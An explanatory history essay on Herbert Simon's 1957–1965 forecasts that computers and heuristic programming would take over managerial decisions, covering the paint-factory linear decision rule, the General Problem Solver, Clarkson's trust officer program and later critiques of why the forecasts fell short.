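# Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that heuristic programming would automate managerial decisions

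## Programmed decisions, nonprogrammed decisions and heuristic programming

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American organisation theorist who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh from 1949 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, he wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. He drew on both fields in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), a 50-page book for managers published as the third volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures. Simon argued that mathematics and computers were already taking over the routine part of a manager's decisions, and that a newer technique, heuristic programming, would extend this to the part that managers left to judgment.

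Simon treated "decision making" as practically a synonym for managing, so he needed to explain what a decision consists of. *意思決定と経営情報 (1)*, a 1969 Japanese study of decision-making and management information by 中辻 (Nakatsuji), covers Simon's explanation in detail. Simon divided a decision into three phases. In the intelligence phase, a name he took from the military sense of the word, the manager searches the surroundings for occasions that call for a decision. In the design phase the manager invents, develops and analyses possible courses of action, and in the choice phase picks one of them. For example, a warehouse manager might notice that deliveries are arriving late (intelligence), work out three ways of rerouting the trucks (design) and settle on one (choice).

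Simon placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed, with most real decisions somewhere in between. Programmed decisions are repetitive and routine, and the organisation has a definite procedure for them, so nobody has to work them out afresh each time. Reordering a part whenever stock falls to 200 is an example. Nonprogrammed decisions are novel, unstructured and consequential. They have no ready procedure because the matter has not come up before, its structure is obscure or complex, or it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Deciding whether to build a company's first factory abroad would be an example. Simon took the word "program" from computing and used it to mean a detailed prescription that governs the sequence of a system's responses to a complex task. A clerk's rulebook therefore counts as a program, with or without a computer.

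The book centres on a table that pairs each kind of decision with the techniques organisations had traditionally used for it and those that had appeared since the Second World War.

| Kind of decision | Traditional techniques | Modern techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed: routine and repetitive; the organisation develops specific procedures | Habit; clerical routine, in the form of standard operating procedures; organisation structure, meaning shared expectations, a system of subgoals and defined channels of information | Operations research, including mathematical analysis, models and computer simulation; electronic data processing |
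| Nonprogrammed: one-off, ill-structured, new matters of policy; people fall back on general problem-solving | Judgment, intuition and creativity; rules of thumb from experience; selection and training of executives | Heuristic problem-solving, applied both to training human decision makers and to writing heuristic computer programs |

Simon could describe how the traditional techniques for programmed decisions worked and how firms had improved them. Habit was the most common, but habits are stored in people's nervous systems, where nobody can inspect them, so firms wrote them down as procedures. He could name few traditional techniques for nonprogrammed decisions that anyone could describe in detail. For these decisions, firms chose people who seemed to have good judgment, trained them in basic principles and rotated them through jobs.

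The boundary between the two rows also moves, because a decision is nonprogrammed only as long as nobody has a procedure for it. 中辻 points out that the new mathematical methods were already moving some decisions from the lower left of the table to the upper right. A decision that a manager made by judgment in 1950 might be made by calculation by 1960.

### Operations research and the paint factory

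Operations research uses mathematical models to find the best decision in a well-defined problem. It grew out of the Second World War. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that scientists, mathematicians and statisticians took up questions of military management and logistics during the war. His 1960 book gave a general recipe for operations research. The analyst builds a mathematical model that reflects the important features of the situation and suits an available method of calculation. The analyst then defines a criterion function, a formula that scores every possible course of action, usually by its cost or profit. After estimating the model's constants from the firm's data, the analyst calculates which action scores best.

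The recipe works only if someone can express the important features as numbers, measure the constants, fit the problem to a known method and finish the computation at a reasonable cost. Simon had found a case that failed the first condition in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds. Two agencies ran them jointly and kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return on each. They could not, because no measurable relation connected dollars to results, and because one administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

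Scheduling a factory's production is a much more structured problem. With money from the Office of Naval Research, Simon and his Carnegie colleagues Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth studied the Springdale paint plant of the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, writes that the plant's manager had some 1,500 regular items, most of them with wide seasonal swings in sales, and had to decide each month how much to make and how many people to employ. If production follows orders exactly, the plant has to hire and fire all year, but with a constant workforce, paint piles up in some months and runs out in others.

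The team's answer was the linear decision rule, which Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, presented as a replacement for the manager's rule of thumb. Write W for the size of the workforce, P for production, I for the stock left at the end of the month (less any back orders) and S for sales. Gelders, in *A Tutorial on Production Models*, sets out the monthly cost as the sum of four items, where every c is a constant that the analyst estimates for the plant:

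- regular payroll: c₁Wₜ
- hiring and layoffs: c₂(Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁)²
- overtime: c₃(Pₜ − c₄Wₜ)² + c₅Pₜ − c₆Wₜ
- inventory and back orders: c₇(Iₜ − c₈ − c₉Sₜ)²

The squares mean that small departures from the ideal cost little and large ones cost a great deal, in either direction. The problem is to minimise the total over the planning period, given that each month's closing stock equals the opening stock plus production minus sales. The solution is a pair of formulas. The one for production reads

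Pₜ = (a weighted sum of the sales forecasts for the next 12 months) + b₁Wₜ₋₁ − b₂Iₜ₋₁ + b₃

and the one for the workforce has the same form with different weights.

A simplified one-month example shows why squared costs lead to such a simple rule. Suppose the crew can make 100 barrels without overtime, forecast sales are 130, opening stock is 40 and the target for closing stock is 50. Meeting the target requires production of 130 + 50 − 40 = 140 barrels. If the plant makes P barrels, let overtime cost (P − 100)² and missing the stock target cost (140 − P)². The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives 2(P − 100) = 2(140 − P), or P = 120. In general, P is half of (crew capacity + forecast sales + target stock − opening stock). The slope of a squared term is a straight line, so the best decision is a weighted sum of quantities the manager already knows.

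Simon proved that squared costs also let the manager use only the expected value of future sales and ignore the rest of the probability distribution. Greater uncertainty raises the expected cost, but by the same amount whatever the plant decides to produce.

According to Klein, the team needed three man-hours with a desk calculator to set up the rule and five minutes a month to apply it. They compared six years of the factory's actual performance with what the rule would have produced, and estimated that it would have saved 8.5% of costs a year. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* (1978) re-examined this comparison and found that management could have achieved virtually all of the saving with a single adjustment to its buffer stock. It also found no company that reported using the rule. At Springdale, according to INFORMS's *20th Century Management Science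 at PPG*, the company did not lay off workers when following the model would have required it. Gelders gives some practical reasons for the poor uptake, including the difficulty of estimating the costs and the assumption that all workers are interchangeable.

So the paint factory is good evidence that a formula could make a middle manager's monthly decision, but little evidence that this formula was very useful. Simpler formulas seem to have done better. In 1978 Simon reported some agreement that formal methods for calculating when and how much to reorder had significantly reduced American firms' average inventories.

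### Searching with rules of thumb

The linear decision rule finds the best answer to a simplified problem, because it treats costs as quadratic and real costs are not exactly so. The alternative is to keep more of the real problem and accept an answer that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. The decision maker sets a level of aspiration, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. In Simon's view neither approach was better in general, but where no tractable formula exists, search is the only option.

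Some problems have too many possible solutions for a computer to check them all. A planner who sets production and workforce for each of ten months, with ten possible levels for each, makes 20 choices with ten options apiece, which gives 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need about three million years to check them all. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens such a search without guaranteeing the best solution, or any solution. Heuristic programming means writing programs that use such rules to search selectively.

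Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist, completed in 1956, was the first well-known heuristic program. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The possible proofs form a tree in which every permitted logical step adds a branch, and the number of branches grows very quickly after a few steps. Logic Theorist kept the search small by working backwards from the theorem. It first checked whether substituting terms in an axiom or earlier theorem would produce the target. If not, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target, and then tried to prove A, which might be easier. To prove "A implies C", it could also look for a known "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter,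 and its proof of one theorem was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

Those methods belong to logic. The same three men designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to keep the strategy of search separate from the subject matter. It used means-ends analysis: compare the present state with the goal, find a difference, and apply an operation that reduces that difference. The program handled three types of goal, which call on one another:

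1. Transform state *a* into state *b*.
2. Reduce a difference between *a* and *b*.
3. Apply operation *Q* to state *a*.

Suppose a sales manager has 40 drums of paint in Pittsburgh and a customer who needs them in Cleveland by Friday. The first goal is to transform "paint in Pittsburgh" into "paint in Cleveland". The two differ in location, and trucks change location, so the next goal is to apply "send by truck". That requires a driver, and nobody is on shift. This new difference creates a smaller problem, which might be solved by calling in someone who is off duty or hiring a carrier. If neither works, the search backs up and moves on to the railway. It continues until a procedure already exists for every remaining subproblem, or until there are no options left.

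### From the assembly line to the executive

In *Summary of a Heuristic Line Balancing Procedure*, Fred Tonge of RAND's mathematics division set out to learn whether the methods behind Logic Theorist and an early chess program would work on a typical industrial problem, the balancing of assembly lines. In this problem, each task takes a known time, some tasks must come before others, and the planner wants the fewest work stations that will deliver the required rate of output.

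In an invented example, a plant must finish one desk lamp every 10 minutes, so no station may have more than 10 minutes of work.

| Task | Minutes | Must follow |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assemble the base | 5 | – |
| B. Wire the socket | 4 | – |
| C. Glue felt under the base | 3 | A |
| D. Fit the switch | 3 | B |
| E. Fit the plug | 3 | B |
| F. Fix the label to the base | 2 | A |

The work adds up to 20 minutes, so the line needs at least two stations. *Assembly Line Balancing*, the guide to a later computer package, lists five rules of thumb for assigning tasks. A common one is to give each station the longest available task that still fits. Station 1 takes A and then B, for 9 minutes, and nothing else fits. Station 2 takes C, D and E, also for 9 minutes. F then needs a third station, whose worker is idle for 8 minutes in every 10.

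Tonge's program instead began by grouping neighbouring tasks into compound ones to simplify the problem. It then assigned the compound tasks to stations, breaking them up only where necessary, and finally shifted tasks between stations to even out the load. In the lamp example, grouping each opening task with those that depend on it gives A, C and F (10 minutes) and B, D and E (10 minutes), which fills two stations and is the best possible result. A planner could have found this by trying every ordering, since six tasks have at most 720. Thirty tasks have about 2.7 × 10³², too many for anyone to check, and Tonge (1960), in *A Heuristic Program for Assembly Line Balancing*, aimed only for a procedure that was acceptable, though not necessarily optimum. He concluded that the approach had advantages for complex problems of industrial management.

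Line balancing has a clear goal and a simple test of success, but Simon expected heuristic programming to work beyond such problems because he thought people generally solve problems the way the General Problem Solver does. They set a goal, identify what stands between them and it, search memory for something that reduces the gap, and break the problem into smaller ones until they reach some they know how to solve. If so, an executive's judgment is a selective search guided by unwritten rules, and a programmer who can discover these rules can write them down. Geoffrey Clarkson soon tried this with a bank officer who chose investments for trusts.

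Heuristic programs also did not need a numerical criterion function, a requirement that had kept operations research away from policy questions. Logic Theorist, for example, manipulated symbols and needed no quantities. Heuristic programs could not guarantee an optimal solution, but this mattered little when the alternative was a human manager, since managers satisfice too. The move from logic back to management was also shorter than it may look. *Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011) traces artificial intelligence itself to studies of mental work that aimed to automate routine decisions in large organisations.

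The argument is weakest on ill-structured problems, those whose goals, options or tests of success are not fixed at the start. Means-ends analysis needs a description of the present state, a description of the goal and a way to measure the distance between them. In logic all of these are exact. In a business, as 中辻 observes, success depends on how reliably anyone can classify and evaluate the states of the system. Executives also do a good deal of their work earlier, in the intelligence phase, when someone has to decide what the problem is. The General Problem Solver could begin only after someone had made that decision and entered the problem. In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn reported that executives who read the same business case differed over the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly named sales, while manufacturing executives mostly named internal organisation.

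## What Simon predicted between 1957 and 1965

### The 1957 talk

Simon presented his forecast to operations researchers three years before the book came out. On 14 November 1957, he spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's national meeting in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

Simon and Newell started with the limits of operations research, their audience's field. In the extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, they call a problem ill-structured if the field's methods cannot handle it. An executive who drafts a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers, and it is hard to define a good score for a public relations department. Simon told the audience that no algorithm was available for most practical problems. Most of the decisions executives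 faced, including most of the important ones, tended to be ill-structured. Operations research had so far done more for factory managers and scheduling clerks than for vice-presidents and boards.

In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, Klahr and Leavitt quote the passage by Simon and Newell that bears most directly on managers. Simon and Newell predicted that three years of research into human judgment would soon bring the computer to bear on "the very core of managerial activity", meaning judgment, intuition and the making of complex decisions. They gave no date, and "bring to bear on" is vague enough to describe a computer that advises a manager or one that replaces a manager.

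Simon and Newell said that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged exclusively to humans, because any large high-speed computer could be programmed to show them. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He could point to Logic Theorist, a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a program that played checkers fairly well, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. Another computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer from customers' specifications. That was commercially useful, but it was an engineer's job, and none of the programs made the kind of decision that goes to a vice-president.

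The talk is best known for four predictions of what would happen by 1967. By then, a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. None of the four predictions is about management. The talk's broadest claim had no firm date. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

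The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming, a standard technique of operations research, objected in the same journal. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Bellman thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what the words meant for a machine. Simon and Newell (1958), in their *Letter to the Editor*, answered his charges that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They replied that they had used the words without explanation because they meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", which suggests that they intended even the talk's boldest lines literally.

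### The 1960 book and the corporation essay

In 1960 Simon put a date on the wider claim. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, he considered what jobs people would hold in 20 years and wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which meant by 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the passage at length.

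The passage has no separate date for nonprogrammed decisions, but "any work" includes them. Simon also expected people to keep doing "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", for economic reasons. So he predicted that computers would be able to make every managerial decision by 1980, and that firms would hand over a good part of the work, though not all of it.

He gave a fuller timetable in an essay of the same year. The editors of a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's Graduate School of Industrial Administration had asked him to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his answer. Simon saw two technologies coming together. Programmers could now write complex programs for "thinking" and "deciding" tasks, and engineers were rapidly automating production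 and clerical work. He concluded (p. 22) that in "much less than twenty-five years" there would be "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". He also expected, within the same period, a tested theory of human thinking and its interaction with emotions, attitudes and values.

Ten pages later, Simon gave a shorter deadline. He wrote that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off" and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". He thought that engineers were much further from replacing the eyes, hands and legs. The two dates are compatible because he expected machines to match the brain by about 1970 and the rest of the worker before 1985. Since managers' work is nearly all problem solving and handling information, his reasoning implies that the technical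 means to replace an executive should have arrived before the means to replace a janitor.

The essay also describes two ways to automate work. A designer can build a machine that adapts to a changing environment, or can simplify and stabilise the environment until a less adaptable machine will do. Langlois gives the example of the American West, which explorers crossed on foot, relying on the human ability to cope with rough ground, before railway companies laid track across it. A firm can likewise turn a decision into a programmed one by changing the problem. If a bank makes every loan applicant fill in the same form and rejects any case that does not fit it, the loan officer needs less judgment, and a simple procedure may be enough.

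### Bookkeepers, stenographers and executives

Simon separated what machines could do from what firms would use them for. He wrote in the essay that a prediction that people would be able to build thinking and deciding machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". To predict their use, he turned to comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything.

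In Simon's example, computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise, even though computers are faster at both jobs.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an office has bookkeeping and dictation that would each take its staff 1,000 hours, and it has one hour of computer time. If the computer does the bookkeeping, it finishes all of it and leaves the staff 1,000 hours of dictation. If it takes dictation instead, it does only 100 hours' worth and leaves the staff 1,900 hours of work. The office should therefore give the computer the bookkeeping, which raises dictation's share of staff time from half to all.

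The result depends on computer time being scarce or expensive. Suppose both kinds of clerk earn $2 an hour and a computer costs $500 an hour. The computer then does a bookkeeper's hour of work for 50 cents and a stenographer's for $5, so only the bookkeepers lose their jobs. If the price of the computer falls to $100 an hour, the stenographer's hour of work costs $1, and it pays to automate dictation too unless stenographers accept half their old wage. Comparative advantage determines the order in which jobs are automated, but how many are automated depends on prices.

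Simon applied the same logic to management. If computers were 100 times faster than executives at making investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with decisions of equal quality in both cases, firms would let computers make the investments while executives dealt with the grievances. Simon was not reserving the important decisions for people, since investment decisions are often large and consequential. Executives would handle grievances even though computers could settle them just as well and faster.

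In the book he listed where he thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage:

- some forms of manual work in rough, irregular surroundings
- the control of some kinds of machinery, such as earth-moving equipment
- some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving
- some services in which people need to deal with each other face to face

Simon expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it. He based the list on what he called "armchair analysis", which he said he had no time to report in detail. He did not say which kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving would stay with people, which is the main question for a forecast about managers.

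### The "any work" sentence

The line about "any work that a man can do" is one of the most quoted predictions in the history of artificial intelligence, but it is usually misdated. Writers tend to cite page 96 of Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). For example, AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, lists the prediction as a forecast made in 1965 for 1985.

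The 1965 book is largely a reprint. Library cataloguers record it as a later edition of *The New Science of Management Decision*, which regained its original title in a revised edition in 1977. The 1965 version also included material from the corporation essay. The sociologist Daniel Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, quoted the book's passage on bookkeepers and stenographers. Gray (1970), in a hostile review for the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily*, found that the book repeated the forecast about "any and all human functions", still with a span of less than 25 years. Gray also noted that Simon explicitly said machines would take over nonprogrammed decisions as well as programmed ones. By Gray's account, Simon expected automation to reach the physician and the corporate vice-president.

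Counting from 1965 gives Simon five extra years. It also tends to separate the sentence from its context, a lecture to managers about the division of labour. The sentence opens with "Technologically", and the next one opens with "Economically" and leads into the list of jobs people would keep.

Muehlhauser argues from this context that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the prediction. He writes that since Simon thought humans would keep a comparative advantage in many areas, it is not so clear that Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser is right that Simon did not predict a world without human workers in 1980, though many people who quote the sentence alone probably think he did. Simon may also have had in mind many specialised machines that could together do any job, rather than one machine with general intelligence.

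But the argument from comparative advantage does not work. A worker can have a comparative advantage while being worse at everything, as the stenographers are in Simon's example. That people would keep some jobs therefore does not show that machines couldn't do them, and Simon said that they could. The essay makes the same claim in different words and adds that machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, seems to have understood Simon this way. Muehlhauser himself quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Simon's sentence is better read plainly, as a forecast that machines would be technically capable of all human work by 1980.

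Other experts of the period expected much less than Simon. Muehlhauser quotes the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepared for decisions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. But in 1963 he predicted only that computers would eventually handle a large fraction of low-level decisions, and he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off.

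### The dispute over jobs

Simon described himself as a technological radical and an economic conservative. He thought computers would be able to do anything a person could do, and that the economy would absorb them much as it had absorbed earlier machines. Bell, who recommended the 1965 book as the best short study of automation, explained Simon's economic view. Automation means fewer workers per unit of output, but the total number of jobs depends on how much people want to buy. Bell cited a government survey of ten federal agencies in which data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines had displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2% of those, about 32 people, had lost their jobs.

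The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed *The Shape of Automation* in March 1966 and, as Simon summarised him, insisted that automation posed serious long-range problems of unemployment or glut. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that May. He agreed that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed them out of the labour market. After half a century of rapid technological advance, American unemployment was below 4% and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment.

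Simon and Heilbroner argued about glut in light of Simon's projections that average income would reach $14,000 a year in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. These figures imply growth of about 3.5% a year. Heilbroner feared that so much consumption would turn the economy into a "vomitorium". Simon trusted people to find reasonable ways to spend the money, and thought that the economic problems of his own generation and the next came from scarcity. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*, he complained that Heilbroner and other alarmists were pushing automation towards the top of a liberal agenda that had more important items on it.

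Simon had the stronger argument about the 1960s, but his evidence is weaker for the period after his own deadlines. The machines of the previous half-century had replaced muscle and routine paperwork, and the workers they displaced could move to jobs that no machine could do. If Simon's technical forecast came true, there would be no such jobs. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but that would not guarantee them a living wage. Gray pointed to a comparison with horses that Simon had mentioned in the book. The number of horses fell from 21 million in 1915 to 2 million in 1960, because a horse "could no longer produce enough to pay its keep". Simon argued mathematically that mechanisation does not cause unemployment. He also offered a moral rule that a society that gains from a change should generously compensate the people it would otherwise harm.

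His dated and undated forecasts from these years were:

| Where | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with Newell, November 1957 | Computers brought to bear on the "very core of managerial activity" | None |
| Same talk | World chess champion; important new theorem; music of aesthetic value; most psychological theories in the form of programs or statements about them | 1967 |
| Same talk | Machines able to handle the full range of problems to which people have applied their minds | "A visible future" |
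| *The New Science of Management Decision*, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do, with people keeping some jobs, including some nonprogrammed problem solving | 1980 |
| "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", 1960 | Machines that duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling | 1970 |
| Same essay | Technical capability to replace people in every function in organisations; a tested theory of human thinking | Well before 1985 |
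| Letter on *The Shape of Automation*, May 1966 | Average income of $14,000, then $28,000 | 1986, then 2006 |

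## Computers in management from 1960 to the late 1980s

### The trust investment officer

The best early evidence for Simon's forecast came from Geoffrey Clarkson, a doctoral student at Carnegie, who wrote a program to imitate a bank's trust investment officer. The officer invested money that the bank managed for other people and decided which shares each account should buy. Clarkson interviewed the officer, studied past accounts and recorded what the officer said when thinking aloud. He turned what he learned into a program with four steps:

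1. Use facts about the beneficiary, such as age, income and tax position, to set a goal for the account: growth, income or a mixture.
2. Look up the industries that suit that goal.
3. In each industry, take companies one at a time from a list of acceptable shares and put each through a series of yes-or-no tests, for example on its dividend yield and past growth. Choose the first company that passes.
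4. Divide the money among the chosen companies and work out how many shares to buy.

In Simon's term, the program satisficed.

Clarkson tested the program on four accounts that the officer had handled in 1960. The first was a growth account with $22,000 to invest. The program and the officer both bought Dow Chemical, IBM, Merck and Owens-Corning Fiberglas, in nearly the same quantities. For the fifth company, the program chose General American Transportation and the officer chose Corning Glass. The other three portfolios also matched closely.

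The officer's job took training and judgment, but fairly simple rules reproduced most of the choices, as Simon's theory implied they would. Still, four portfolios from one officer are a small test. Clarkson also measured how well the program copied the officer, not how well the shares performed, so a program that repeated the officer's mistakes would have scored well. The task also suited a computer better than most executive work does, because it recurred often and the list of acceptable shares had narrowed the options before the program started.

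### Four waves of computing

Klahr and Leavitt wrote in a 1967 paper that heuristic programs were "not yet much apparent in industry". They described these programs as the fourth wave of computing in companies. In the first, firms bought computers as fast arithmetic machines to do clerks' work. In the second, from about 1955, operations research programs took over some production scheduling and inventory control. The third, information systems that joined computers to communications networks, was just arriving. Computers had not much affected top managers' jobs and had not eliminated middle management.

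One of the information systems they described belonged to Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer. More than 100 sales offices could send orders by teletype to a central computer, which found the goods in the warehouse nearest the customer, printed the invoice and updated the stock records. If stock had fallen too low, it also calculated how much to reorder. It began sending shipping instructions within three seconds on average. The system replaced several classes of clerks, inventory controllers and supervisors, but it made only programmed decisions.

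Klahr and Leavitt, who worked in Simon's tradition, still expected a spurt of heuristic programming within a few years. But they admitted that their predictions closely resembled those Simon and Newell had made more than eight years earlier, and took this as a sign of how long the field had been on a plateau.

Leavitt had also made a forecast, with Thomas Whisler, in "Management in the 1980's", a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. They predicted that computers and management science would reduce the number of middle managers, that large companies would centralise again, and that top managers would take on more of the creative work. In 1967 Leavitt and Klahr pointed out that 1966 was still 20 years short of 1986.

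*Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a 1968 note in *Management Science*, answered yes if automation meant planning with systems, investing in the latest machines, reacting quickly to customers and using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. If it meant making all decisions in advance and doing without business judgment, management would not be automated "by 1975 or ever". A firm could meet the first definition without handing any important decision to a machine.

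In *Slimming Management's Midriff*, an essay from the 1980s, the management writer Peter Drucker observed that in many companies middle management, the layers between the first-line supervisor and the top, had been growing three or four times faster than sales. This is strong evidence against Leavitt and Whisler's predictions about how firms would be organised, but weaker evidence against Simon, because the forecasts to which he gave dates were about what computers would be technically able to do. The programs' actual capabilities are more important evidence about his forecast.

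### Why heuristic programming stalled

Heuristics make a search smaller, but the search usually still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose each decision in a plan has ten options, and good heuristics eliminate seven. Ten decisions leave 59,049 possible plans, which a computer checking a million plans a second can get through in a fraction of a second. Twenty decisions leave about 3.5 billion plans, which would take about an hour, and thirty leave about 200 trillion, which would take six and a half years. A computer ten times as fast could handle only about two more decisions in the same time.

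The programs also needed people to formulate the problem. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, noted that someone had to give the General Problem Solver a starting point, a goal, the conditions under which each operation applies and a table showing which operations reduce which differences. Executives considering their company's first factory abroad would have to decide what counts as success, which facts about the country matter and what each possible move would change. By then they would have done much of the difficult work. When Newell and George Ernst published a book on the General Problem Solver in 1969, it had solved 11 kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, but none was a business decision.

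Klahr and Leavitt thought the most serious limitation of heuristic programs was that they were single-minded. A program did not work on problem B while it was solving problem A, or detect anything it was not supposed to detect. In their example, a factory foreman attends to "irrational" things that a scheduling program leaves out. The program is useful only if those things don't matter to the task. They thought this flexible attention became more important further up the hierarchy, where choosing the right problem is often harder than solving it.

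In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for RAND, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that searching through alternatives is only part of how people find a good move in chess. They first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, drawing on a background awareness of the whole position, and only then count out particular moves. In his view, Newell and Simon's programs avoided this first step because the programmers had already separated the essential from the inessential. Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could supply the missing background as a list of facts and rules, because someone has to judge which facts are relevant in a given situation, and a rule for judging relevance would need a further rule for when to apply it.

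Dreyfus was right about how much the programmers contributed. His argument about rules is strong against programs that depend on people writing down everything relevant, as all the serious candidates for management work did at the time. It is weaker as a proof about computers in general, because people judge relevance somehow, and Dreyfus did not show that no machine could do it by other means.

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, began his protest paper *Models and Managers* (1970) by stating that managers "practically never use" management science models. Looking back in *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he listed four obstacles. Good models were hard to find, because many left out the variables a manager could control. Estimating a model's constants from data was even harder. Managers did not understand the models, so they rejected them and went back to very simple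 mental ones. Most models were also incomplete on critical issues, often because nobody had credible measurements.

Firms could in principle train managers to understand a model. The other three obstacles were technical, so they bear directly on Simon's forecast. A model that omits the most important part of a decision cannot make that decision, even if the manager is willing to use it.

Henry Mintzberg, a management researcher at McGill University, questioned whether executives spent their days making the kind of decision these models described. For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), he observed five chief executives for a week each. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and a tenth lasted more than an hour. They spent 78% of their time talking with people, and they valued gossip and hearsay because these reached them before reports did. Most of this information never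 entered a computer. To replace such an executive, a machine would have needed to gather information from people all day, which the heuristic programs of the time could not do. However, five executives are a small sample, and a short conversation may still involve a decision that follows rules.

### Simon's reply

In his 1973 paper, Simon tried to show that ill-structured problems did not need a new kind of program. He listed the usual conditions for a well-structured problem, which include a definite test for any solution, a complete description of the possible states and moves, and an accurate account of how actions affect the outside world. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. He argued that hardly any real problem meets these conditions.

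Simon concluded that even chess is well structured only "in the small" and is ill structured over a whole game. The best move exists in principle, but no computer can search far enough to find it, so a program chooses the move with the best approximate score. The opponent then does something unexpected, and the program faces a new problem.

He thought the same was true of designing a house. The architect starts with little more than a budget and the client's needs, and has no complete list of possible materials and shapes or of tests for success. But the word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind a roof and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind a heating system. The architect then remembers, or looks up in a handbook, what the heating has to do, such as keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and now has a fairly clear problem to solve.

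Simon proposed a program with two parts. A problem solver like the General Problem Solver would work on the current small problem. A recognition system would detect familiar features and use them to retrieve new goals, constraints and options from a very large memory. The recognition system could interrupt the problem solver and change the problem it was working on.

He supported this by describing how the British Admiralty designed battleships around 1920. The Sea Lords set the speed, armour and guns in general terms, then specialists designed the engines, magazines, electrical equipment and so on. About 14 departments helped settle the final details. Each department had a reasonably clear task, although the project as a whole had no clear structure at the start.

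The example also shows a gap in the argument. Sir Oswyn Murray, who wrote the account, said the most difficult stage came when the departments' requirements clashed and they had to meet at round-table conferences to find the compromises that would least impair the ship. Simon's scheme covers how a program might retrieve each requirement, but offers much less on how it would decide which one to sacrifice, a choice senior executives are often there to make.

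Simon saw merit in the claim that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, but he denied that structuring was the only real problem solving. If it were, he argued, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem. This is a good reply for puzzles and routine management, but it helps less with the decisions at the centre of his forecast, which are nonprogrammed partly because they have not come up before.

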